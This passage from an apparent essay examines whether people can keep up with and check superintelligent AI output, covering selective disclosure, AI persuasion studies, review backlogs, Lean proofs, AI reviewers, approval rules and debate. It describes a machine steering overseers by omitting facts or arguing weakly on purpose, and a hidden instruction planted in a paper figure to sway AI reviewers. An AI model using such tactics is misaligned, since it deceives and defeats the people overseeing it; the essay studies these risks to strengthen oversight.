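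A speaker who understands how listeners correct for selection can exploit that correction. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* treats each argument as a measurement that a speaker may have selected. A listener who assumes she is hearing the best case for a claim should become less confident in the claim if that case is weak. A machine could therefore make a truthful but weak case for a proposal it wanted people to reject. A commenter, Kingreaper, had noticed this trick in the diamond example, where the owner of a rival box might pay the arguer to argue badly.

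There may be no general method for making the correction perfectly. In a later post, *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski considers a listener who believes the speaker is honest but takes seriously every computable rule it might use to choose its statements. He argues that to be consistent, she would have to know in advance which mathematical statements an honest speaker could never make, and no computer program can work that out in every case. People can still make rough corrections, as they do with advertisements. But when the speaker might be using almost any rule, it is optimistic to assume a perfect Bayesian listener like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge.

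### How people respond to silence and to one-sided facts

Real listeners fall short of this ideal even in simple games. In an experiment reported in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), one player held private information and decided whether to share it with another, who then acted. The informed players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough when they were told nothing, at least without repeated feedback on their results. The informed players predicted these reactions accurately on average, and those who expected more trust withheld more.

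The example of the sellers with certificates shows how buyers can lose money through this kind of trust. If buyers always paid 0.5 for a silent seller's product, every seller whose product was worth less than 0.5 would stay silent, and buyers would be paying 0.5 for products worth 0.25 on average. Buyers might learn from feedback to pay less, as they seem to have done in the laboratory. But a decision that leads to a point of no return gives people no feedback to learn from.

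The largest studies of AI persuasion test something close to selective disclosure, because the researchers gave each AI system a side to argue and let it choose the facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no such conversation.

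They also told the models to use different strategies. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values persuaded people less than facts did, and giving the model personal information about the listener added less than one point. Differences in how many checkable claims the models made accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions.

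Many of those claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. A machine that said only true things might therefore be almost as persuasive, as long as it had enough true facts to support its case.

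*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI systems with skilled people. The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Participants exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI system, usually for about 14 minutes, and nobody told them which it was. The table gives the average change in participants' opinions compared with people who had a neutral chat.

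| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | Additional points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness improved by an amount small enough that it could have been chance. Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, they still couldn't match the AI after seeing how it worked.

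The AI only matched the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its arguments were therefore probably no better than the debaters', message for message. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of the difference, but the limited AI also wrote less and kept people waiting, so the test can't completely separate these causes.

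The participants may have been right to change their minds, since new and relevant facts are often a good reason to do so. Testing whether they moved too far would have required giving them the best facts from the other side as well, but each conversation had only one persuader. Still, participants don't seem to have examined the claims closely. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. People who don't notice false claims are also unlikely to notice when a relevant fact has been left out.

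In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants were also paid, and they spent a quarter of an hour reading the AI's arguments, which is more attention than people usually give. Both facts are reassuring about elections, where a campaign has to reach millions of people and hold their support until they vote, but less so about a committee whose approval a machine's plan needs. Its members would read the explanation as part of their job, and their approval would stand even if they later changed their minds.

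### Questions, penalties and second opinions

People can question a machine as well as listen to it, and questions are powerful if it has to answer truthfully. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one item from a list of a million, since 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. People can even ask about ideas they have never imagined, for example with "Do you know of anything that would make us reject this plan?" The medieval householder could have asked his visitor, "Do you know any way of sending messages that I've never heard of?", and the visitor would have had to mention radio.

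Asking the machine whether it knows anything that would make people reject a plan works only if the machine must answer and the question leaves it no room to evade. Whether people would reject a plan depends on how they hear about it. If the machine could surround an alarming fact with fifty comforting ones and still win approval, it could truthfully answer no. It would be better to ask whether the plan's strongest critic could use anything the machine knows to turn people against it.

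It also helps if the questioners already know something. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that companies withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the company has received information. An inspector would therefore benefit from establishing that a machine has studied a subject, even before she learns what it found. *Designing Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2023) considers a questioner who has evidence that may expose a suspect's lies, and finds that she gets the best results by revealing it during a back-and-forth conversation. This section has assumed that the machine never lies, but in practice people would need evidence that could expose its lies before they could safely assume this.

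People could also punish a machine for keeping quiet. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies with a legal duty to disclose still decide whether to obey by comparing what they would gain and lose. If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, a fine has to be more than ten times the gain from hiding to deter such a company. A penalty therefore works only if people can discover what the machine knew and can still punish it when they do, which they could not if hiding the idea had given it lasting control.

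A stricter policy, which doesn't depend on catching anyone, is to treat every silence as the worst possible news and reject any plan that comes without a full account of its risks. In Dye's example this would make speakers disclose all their evidence, because anyone with evidence that a plan is worth more than zero would do better to show it. But people would also reject plans that nobody has evidence about. Once every informed speaker discloses, silence means only ignorance, and the plans rejected for it are worth 0.5 on average. People would be tempted to make exceptions, and once the machine could count on exceptions, it could start hiding things again. So the policy works only if the listeners can bind themselves to keep it even when it looks wasteful, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow needed the speaker to be bound.

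A second source can reveal what the first one left out. In the industrial example, a rival engineer who insisted on a ten-year trial would catch some of the processes that did their damage late. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their prosecutor needs full control over what information comes out, so even one unexpected witness could spoil his plan. A second AI system might expose omissions by debating the first. Such debates belong with the approval rules discussed later.

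The second source can correct an omission only if it knows about it and wants to reveal it, and if people can tell whether the source is right. If the source may be wrong, the speaker can still steer people somewhat by leaving things out. Guttman, Kremer and colleagues (2024) modeled a manager who decides what to disclose without knowing what the news will report, when the news may be real or fake. The manager still never reveals values below a certain level.

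The sources also need to be independent. If two reviewers each find 80 percent of a plan's hidden flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent of the flaws will get past both. If the second reviewer is an AI system that learned from the same data as the first and has the same blind spots, they could both miss the same 20 percent. A second system that had the same goal as the machine that proposed the plan would be worse still, because it would have the same reasons to leave things out.

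## How speed and volume limit what people can follow

Premise 5 of the cancellation argument is that people can follow the explanations as fast as they arrive. To test this premise on its own, suppose the machine is completely honest, explains every idea as clearly as it can, and never leaves anything out to steer its readers. People could still fall behind because the machine thinks faster than they do or because it produces more than they have time to read.

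Speed and volume often come together, but they are different problems. KataGo searches thousands of variations before each move but then places one stone, so its opponent has only one move to answer. A large group of machines can produce more than anyone can read even if none of them is fast. OpenAI's 10,000 agents put about 100 years of combined running time into Navier–Stokes in 88 hours.

### A day of reading

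Suppose a mind runs 1,000 times faster than a human. While a person spends eight hours reading one of its explanations, it has the equivalent of about 333 days to think. By the time she finishes, it may have replaced the idea with a better one. If she pauses for half a minute to think of a question, it has the equivalent of more than eight hours to prepare for it.

An honest machine could help her by using the 333 days to write a clearer explanation and work out answers to the questions she is likely to ask. But she still has to read the explanation at her own speed. If an idea takes a working week to absorb even when the explanation is perfect, the machine can do about 19 years of thinking in that week, counting nights and the weekend.

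What it can do with those years depends on the problem. A machine that needs to know how a crop grows has to wait for it to grow. If it thinks for 19 years and publishes a single page, its readers have only one page to catch up on. Speed alone doesn't make premise 5 false, but it makes every delay in reading a bigger disadvantage, because the machine can do so much in the meantime.

### A queue that keeps growing

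Suppose the machine explains 100 ideas a week and all the available experts together can follow 20. The backlog grows by 80 a week and reaches 4,160 after a year. If the experts take ideas in order, one that arrives then waits 208 weeks, or four years, before anyone starts reading it. An idea that arrives a year later waits eight years. In general, if *a* ideas arrive each week and people can follow *s* of them, an idea that arrives after *t* weeks waits (*a*/*s* − 1) × *t* weeks.

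In the earlier model of a machine that was always three ideas ahead, there were enough readers to prevent a backlog. Without enough readers, the machine's lead grows every week. A backlog also increases d, the delay before people understand an idea, in the timing condition d + r < T. If each idea waits four years for a reader, d is at least four years, however clear the explanation is.

More experts would help. If they could follow 40 ideas a week, the backlog after a year would be 3,120 and the wait would be a year and a half. If they could follow 100, there would be no backlog. But it takes years to train an expert, whereas the machine's owner can increase its output by adding chips. The experts could also read the newest ideas first, which would let them follow some promptly, but they would never get to the other 80 from each week because newer ones would always come first.

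### What a sample can find

People who can't read all of a superintelligence's ideas might read a random tenth of them. If only one idea matters, they have a 10 percent chance of reading it. If the danger comes from two ideas that are harmless separately, they have about a 1 percent chance of reading both.

Sampling works much better for common problems than for rare ones. If the machine produces 100 ideas a week, or 5,200 a year, people who read a random tenth would read 520. If one idea in ten contains an error, they should find about 52 errors and could estimate the error rate for the whole year quite well. But if only one idea that year could give somebody control of the power grid, there is a 90 percent chance that it is among the 4,680 nobody read, and the 520 they did read could all be harmless.

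### Code review at twice the pace

Software companies already face a mild version of this problem. Programmers usually propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which colleagues can read and comment on before the changes are merged into the program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

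Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because there were also more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | End of the study |
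|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged into the program | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but by the end approved roughly twice as many without comment. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers as a group were doing more than before, but their work had not grown as fast as the number of pull requests.

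Yet the revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo earlier changes, stayed flat. If lenient reviewers had let much more faulty code through, reverts should have risen, so he and his colleagues take the flat rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, since it fell by only six points.

The other figures show that review became shallower, even though the revert rate stayed flat. The flat rate suggests that shallower review did little visible harm. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught most of the mistakes, or many of the old human comments had been about matters of taste. Reverts may also miss the harm. Somebody has to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change before undoing it, which is harder in code that nobody has read. A security hole may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it.

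He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss some defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

The study covers one company, and a favorable case, because it paid for the tools without limits. Each developer's output only doubled, far less than one would expect from a superintelligence. But by the end of the study, about a third of the changes were reviewed only by machines or not at all.

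### Seven hundred manuscripts in one release

Mathematicians faced a much larger increase. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in August 2026, 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April. OpenAI's August release contained ten results, but on October 6 the company published 722 manuscripts at once.

An internal OpenAI model wrote the 722 manuscripts in an evaluation that covered roughly 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said nearly all the results came from one agent following one instruction, though some took several attempts. A specialist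 reading one manuscript a week would need nearly 14 years to read them all.

Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that some of these revisions repaired proofs or corrected claims. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the main results, or about 42 percent, had a machine-checked proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported about the same share in late November.

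Nobody appears to have counted how many of the manuscripts an expert has read in full. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own area, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a machine-checked proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about results without a machine-checked proof.

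Few of the world's mathematicians know any one subject well enough to do this reading. Toyo Keizai reports that the manuscripts cite Osamu Fujino, an algebraic geometer at Kyoto University, more than anyone else. His name appears in the references of 37 manuscripts. He would be a natural person to check many of them, but he has his own research to do.

Some people have found uses for results they don't understand. The model produced a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times the result had removed several technical complications from his work. He also said in late November that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet, and nobody had verified it. If the proof is wrong, the work that relies on it will need repair.

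### What a Lean proof settles

A machine-checked proof could remove much of this uncertainty. In the language Lean, the author writes both a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. If the kernel accepts the whole proof and the author has added no extra axioms, the theorem follows as written. Unlike a human referee, who may get tired on page 90 and miss a wrong sign, the kernel checks every step equally strictly.

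In November 2026 people used this method on a proof far too long for anyone to read. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that certain points where a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one line, and it describes how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper.

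The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists certified the proof. They checked four things:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiled without errors for dozens of people.
3. The theorem that Alpöge's code proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
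4. Several proof checkers, by different programmers, accepted every step.

One of those checkers took about three minutes and another about 28, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A person who spent ten seconds on each line, reading eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 24 years. Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him saying he presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Researchers are now trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can follow.

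The proof also settled a claim from OpenAI's October release. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, one result there was that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, because it says that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2. People therefore learned that the claim was true 45 days after the October release, without having to check OpenAI's argument for it. Anyone who had spent those weeks studying the argument would have been working on a result that was then superseded by a stronger one.

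After Lean checks a proof, people still have to decide whether the theorem says what they meant, and small details can make it say something else. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. An engineer might use them to state that a tank's water level minus the minimum safe level never falls below zero. She could prove this for any tank, even an empty one, so her valid proof wouldn't show that the tank was safe. The Riemann hypothesis largely avoided this danger because people had written and vetted the statement before the proof existed. A superintelligence's new idea would often need a new statement, which someone would have to examine.

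The check doesn't explain why the theorem is true either, and an explanation published beside the code may be wrong even if the code is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, a written argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the right factors. A student who heard that the proof had passed and then studied the written argument would learn the wrong factors.

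The mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is similar. In one place, the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five. They claim that the Lean check is no evidence that the paper's argument is right, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. So a person who wants to follow the idea still has to check the written explanation herself.

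People also have to find out whether a result is new and what they can do with it. OpenAI's August paper came with Lean proofs, but Scientific American reported that experts spent days on its nearly 250 pages before complaining that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without proper credit.

Formal checking is a defense against volume because people can rely on a checked result without following the proof. Before installing a payment program, a bank could require a proof that the program changes a balance only when the account holder's digital key has signed for it. The bank could then use a million lines of code that nobody had read. But the proof wouldn't protect the bank from a thief who stole the keys, unless someone had thought to include that case in the theorem. For many important plans, such as a new drug or a new election law, nobody knows how to write everything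 that matters as a theorem.

### Reading only what matters

A defender of premise 5 can reply that people don't need to follow most ideas. Nobody reads every patent, and the software company seems to have managed without reading every change. If the machine explains 100 ideas a week and only five could affect who holds power, experts who can follow 20 a week have time for those five.

The experts still have to find the five ideas that matter. Suppose a quick look at an idea takes a tenth as long as following it. A quick look at all 100 would take as much time as following 10, which leaves time to follow 10. This would be enough if a quick look always revealed which five mattered. Buzzard did something similar when he picked out seven relevant manuscripts from thirty, but he was judging relevance to his own field, which he knows well.

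Seeing an idea's importance is often much harder than understanding the idea. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that nobody was likely to for many years. Nuclear weapons appeared five years later, and in the 1970s number theory became the basis of much modern encryption. Hardy understood number theory as well as anyone alive, so studying it more carefully would not have corrected his forecast.

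Ideas may also matter only in combination. A year's output of 5,200 ideas contains about 13.5 million pairs. Even if people followed every idea separately, they couldn't check what each pair made possible together.

The usual shortcuts for deciding what to read are also becoming less reliable. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that a polished manuscript used to indicate months of work, so reviewers could treat clear prose as a rough sign of clear thinking. AI can now write good prose for any paper, and one person can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle.

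Bad writing can mislead readers too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee of Monash University says a colleague found the paper on one of his favorite problems incomprehensible, and would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. If that proof is correct, a sensible way of screening papers would have rejected a correct proof.

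### Summaries

Summaries that cut reading time by 80 percent would let a person cover 100 explanations in the time it takes to read 20, and a typical abstract cuts reading time by much more. A mathematician would need a day or two to read the 40 pages of abstracts for OpenAI's release.

An abstract mostly gives her the claim, without the reason it is true. She could use the list to decide what to read, but she would not yet be following the ideas in the sense the cancellation argument depends on. A good summary of the reasoning would be more useful, perhaps like the short hints Gowers suggested for the unit distance proof. OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

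Even an honest summary leaves things out, so the machine has to guess what its reader would want to know. Suppose it designs a cheap, safe battery that requires a metal found in only one mine. A summary for engineers might reasonably include the cost and charging time but leave the mine for the full text. A government minister would want to know about the mine first, because its owner could control the battery supply.

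People can test summaries by comparing a random sample of them with the full explanations. This would show whether the summaries are usually good, but a rare and important omission would probably be in a summary that nobody checked.

### AI readers

People could also have other AI systems do the reading, since these can work as fast as the generator and read all of its output. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides some evidence of how well such systems judge technical work. In that study, 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. When an AI reviewer raised a point that no human had raised, the point was correct 81.8 percent of the time. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83 percent of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers did, but made only 46.3 percent of the humans' specific criticisms.

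Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two humans. Because AI reviewers share so many blind spots, adding more of them may help less than adding more people.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a large AI conference's trial of AI reviews alongside human ones. Among survey respondents, 53.9 percent found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4 percent thought the AI had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8 percent changed their view of a paper because of the AI review, so most people were using it as an extra opinion.

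AI readers can be wrong or easy to fool. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with a hidden instruction in one of its figures telling AI reviewers to give the paper a good review. The instruction was in tiny letters the same color as the graph. An honest generator wouldn't try this, but people would have to know that it was honest.

Lee asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the best-known results in the October release. The model called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. It may have been right, or it may have failed to understand a correct proof by a stronger system. Someone who can't follow the proof can't easily tell which, and an expert who reads it to find out loses the time that the AI reader was supposed to save.

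People can learn how far to trust an AI reader by testing it on cases where they know the answer. If they hide 50 ideas they know to be dangerous among the generator's explanations, and the AI reader flags all 50, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 6 percent of ideas like those. But people can hide only ideas they already understand, so the test would show much less about how the reader handles kinds of danger nobody has thought of, and people need the most help with those.

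## Requiring the explanation before the action

Under an approval rule, an AI may carry out a proposal only after humans have followed and accepted its explanation. This is the strongest way to repair the cancellation argument, because it no longer depends on people catching up after the AI has acted. Some alignment researchers already aim for something similar. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the speaker hopes that whenever people rely on a system's answer, a human will have fully understood why it is correct.

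The rule works only if the system cannot or does not act without approval. Even then, it restores some of the premises much better than others.

### What the rule repairs

Requiring the explanation first helps premise 3 most. In the timing condition d + r < T, d is the delay between the machine's first use of an idea and the point when people understand it. If people must understand an idea before they approve its use, d is negative. They can also withhold approval until their response is ready. If a machine found a way to break bank encryption, the banks could replace the encryption before they let anyone use or publish the attack.

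Requiring the explanation first works only for effects that the reviewers know about. Suppose people understand a pesticide well before they approve it, and years later it turns out to kill bees. Nobody will have started working on a response to the harm they missed. An explanation can also do harm before anyone approves the action. Reviewers who read how a new explosive works learn how to make it, even if they reject the proposal.

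The rule also helps with premise 5. In the earlier example, the machine explained 100 ideas a week, experts could follow 20, and the machine was free to use the other 80. With an approval rule, the backlog grows just as fast, but the ideas in it stay unused, so people who fall behind lose the benefits of those ideas without facing their dangers. Combinations of approved ideas are still a problem. At 20 approvals a week, people approve 1,040 ideas in a year, which make about 540,000 pairs. That is far fewer than the 13.5 million pairs in the machine's whole output for the year, but still too many for people to examine one by one.

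Premise 2 becomes less demanding, because people only have to judge whether an idea is safe, and if they can't tell, they can refuse. They no longer have to use the idea, counter it or match its author's skill.

Premise 4 gets no such help, because the machine still writes the explanation and chooses what to put in it. If reviewers have time for only 20 of 100 proposals, the machine may also be able to choose which 20 they see. In Dye's model, rejecting every plan without a full account of its risks would force disclosure, but only on questions people think to ask. The rule therefore depends on whether reviewers can find what a proposal leaves out.

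### The dispute over checking and producing

Many people expect reviewers to manage this because checking something is usually easier than producing it. Computer scientists make that intuition precise with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can confirm any yes answer that quickly when given the right evidence.

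One example is the problem of finding out whether some of 60 large whole numbers add up to exactly a given total. There are 2^60 possible selections, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 36 years to get through them. But if someone names the right selection, anyone can add it up in a few minutes. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one that stays fast for long lists of large numbers. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find (P ≠ NP).

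John Wentworth objected that NP contains only problems whose yes answers are easy to check, so the comparison shows at most that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. He also gave an example where checking is harder than solving. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, or halts, such as a single line that prints a word, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it halts. For example, a short program could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Determining whether this program halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

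Christiano replied that people who delegate work rarely have to judge an arbitrary answer. If he asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and gets one that measures 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. If he asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he gets does, he can reject it. Under an approval rule, the machine likewise has to find a proposal that people can see is safe, so people don't have to be able to judge every proposal it could write.

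Wentworth thought this was much less reassuring if the author is working against the checker, because the dangerous proposals are then the ones that look safe, and nobody sends those back. He thought reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one were punishable by death, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that hardly anyone would then feel competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud was enough for delegating work to AI.

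How reliable a reviewer has to be depends on what happens after a miss. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of frauds will deter most people who have a career to lose. If a machine made twenty dangerous proposals, the same reviewer would catch all of them only about 12 percent of the time (0.9 to the 20th power).

Christiano's best point is that a claim that something is wrong can be easy to check even when the flaw was hard to find. Security holes are hard to find because an attacker can concentrate on one spot, while a defender has to look everywhere. But once somebody says where the hole is, other people can usually confirm it quickly, if necessary by running the attack. Wentworth replied that if some holes were hard to confirm even after someone pointed them out, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of known examples proves little. He suggested a contest for deliberately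 obscure code as one place to look for examples. Christiano answered that he had looked at results from a similar contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

Reviewers who approve a program are relying on a different claim, that no flaws remain. They can't show this by pointing to an example, as they could to show that a flaw exists.

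### Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could check the plans that matter

Yudkowsky is more pessimistic still. He is mainly concerned with what he calls a pivotal act, a step drastic enough to stop anyone from later destroying the world with AI. In *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, he argues that if an advanced AI's output could save the world, humans could not check it first. If people can't already carry out such an act, the AI's plan must use facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan will do. He adds that if people could fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field, because they couldn't be sure of understanding even a person of equal intelligence who was trying to fool them.

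A defender of the approval rule can answer that the explanation supplies the missing facts, as physics lessons would for the medieval householder. But people can understand a mechanism completely and still miss its effects. Around 1930, refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed ideal because they don't burn and are hardly poisonous. The engineers fully understood how these fluids cooled a refrigerator. Nobody was hiding anything from them, yet it took until 1974 for two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, to work out that the fluids could destroy the ozone layer.

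The chlorofluorocarbon case also gives Christiano some support. Once Molina and Rowland had identified the danger, other chemists could test the claim, and governments agreed to phase the chemicals out while the damage was still repairable. Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky's claim about checking is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, since in practical research "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also rejects the search for a single pivotal act. He thinks safe AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better alignment research or convincing demonstrations of the risk, and people could examine each of these separately.

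Wentworth thinks this one disagreement accounts for most of the differences between his expectations about AI and Christiano's. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find it was worse than it should be in some way he hadn't known to look for. Buyers don't notice such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same with research that people delegate to AI, because people won't know what to pay attention to.

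Checking fails for different reasons in his other examples. A shopper can't write a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him, because he can't state his long-term values precisely. If an expensive product with a hundred parts fails, a worker who made one of them may never learn whether his part caused the failure. A customer buying software could in principle use formal verification, the kind of machine-checked proof mathematicians now use, but stating exactly what he wants would often take as much work as writing the program. One commenter had the opposite experience with household goods. When he learned more about popular products, he mostly discovered clever features he hadn't known about. A shopper also doesn't need the best possible refrigerator, only one that improves his life.

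All three can agree that people can check some things. For example, a bank can find out whether an attack breaks its encryption by trying it on a copy of its system. They disagree about whether people can check the properties that matter most, such as whether a plan leaves people in control. They also have different tasks in mind. Christiano is thinking of many pieces of research that people can test, reject and try again, while Yudkowsky is thinking of one plan that nobody can repeat.

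Christiano's experience of research is good evidence for the first kind of task and weaker evidence for the second. Engineers find many of the faults in a product only after customers start to use it. An approval rule can allow only small, reversible trials at first, which would catch many of these faults. But a trial can't reveal much about a plan whose important effects appear only at full scale or after a point of no return.

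### Debate as a check on what the machine leaves out

If people can confirm a flaw once somebody names it, they could have a second machine name the flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using this idea, called debate, to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose whatever its opponent left out.

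In their example, a traveler asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler might never have thought about her passport if Bob had been her only adviser.

The method rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, but they also show what debate could do if both sides played perfectly. Write H for the judge's verdict and q for the question. With a single machine, the judge can only confirm that there is some evidence x for which H(q, x) is yes. With an opponent, she can rely on a stronger statement:

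there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) is yes

Here x is a proposal and y is an objection. The statement means the proposal survives every objection, which is what reviewers need to know before they approve it. The judge hears only the best objection that a motivated opponent could find, rather than examining them all. If it fails, she can assume that the weaker ones would fail too. With more rounds, a judge with limited time could in theory settle any question in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

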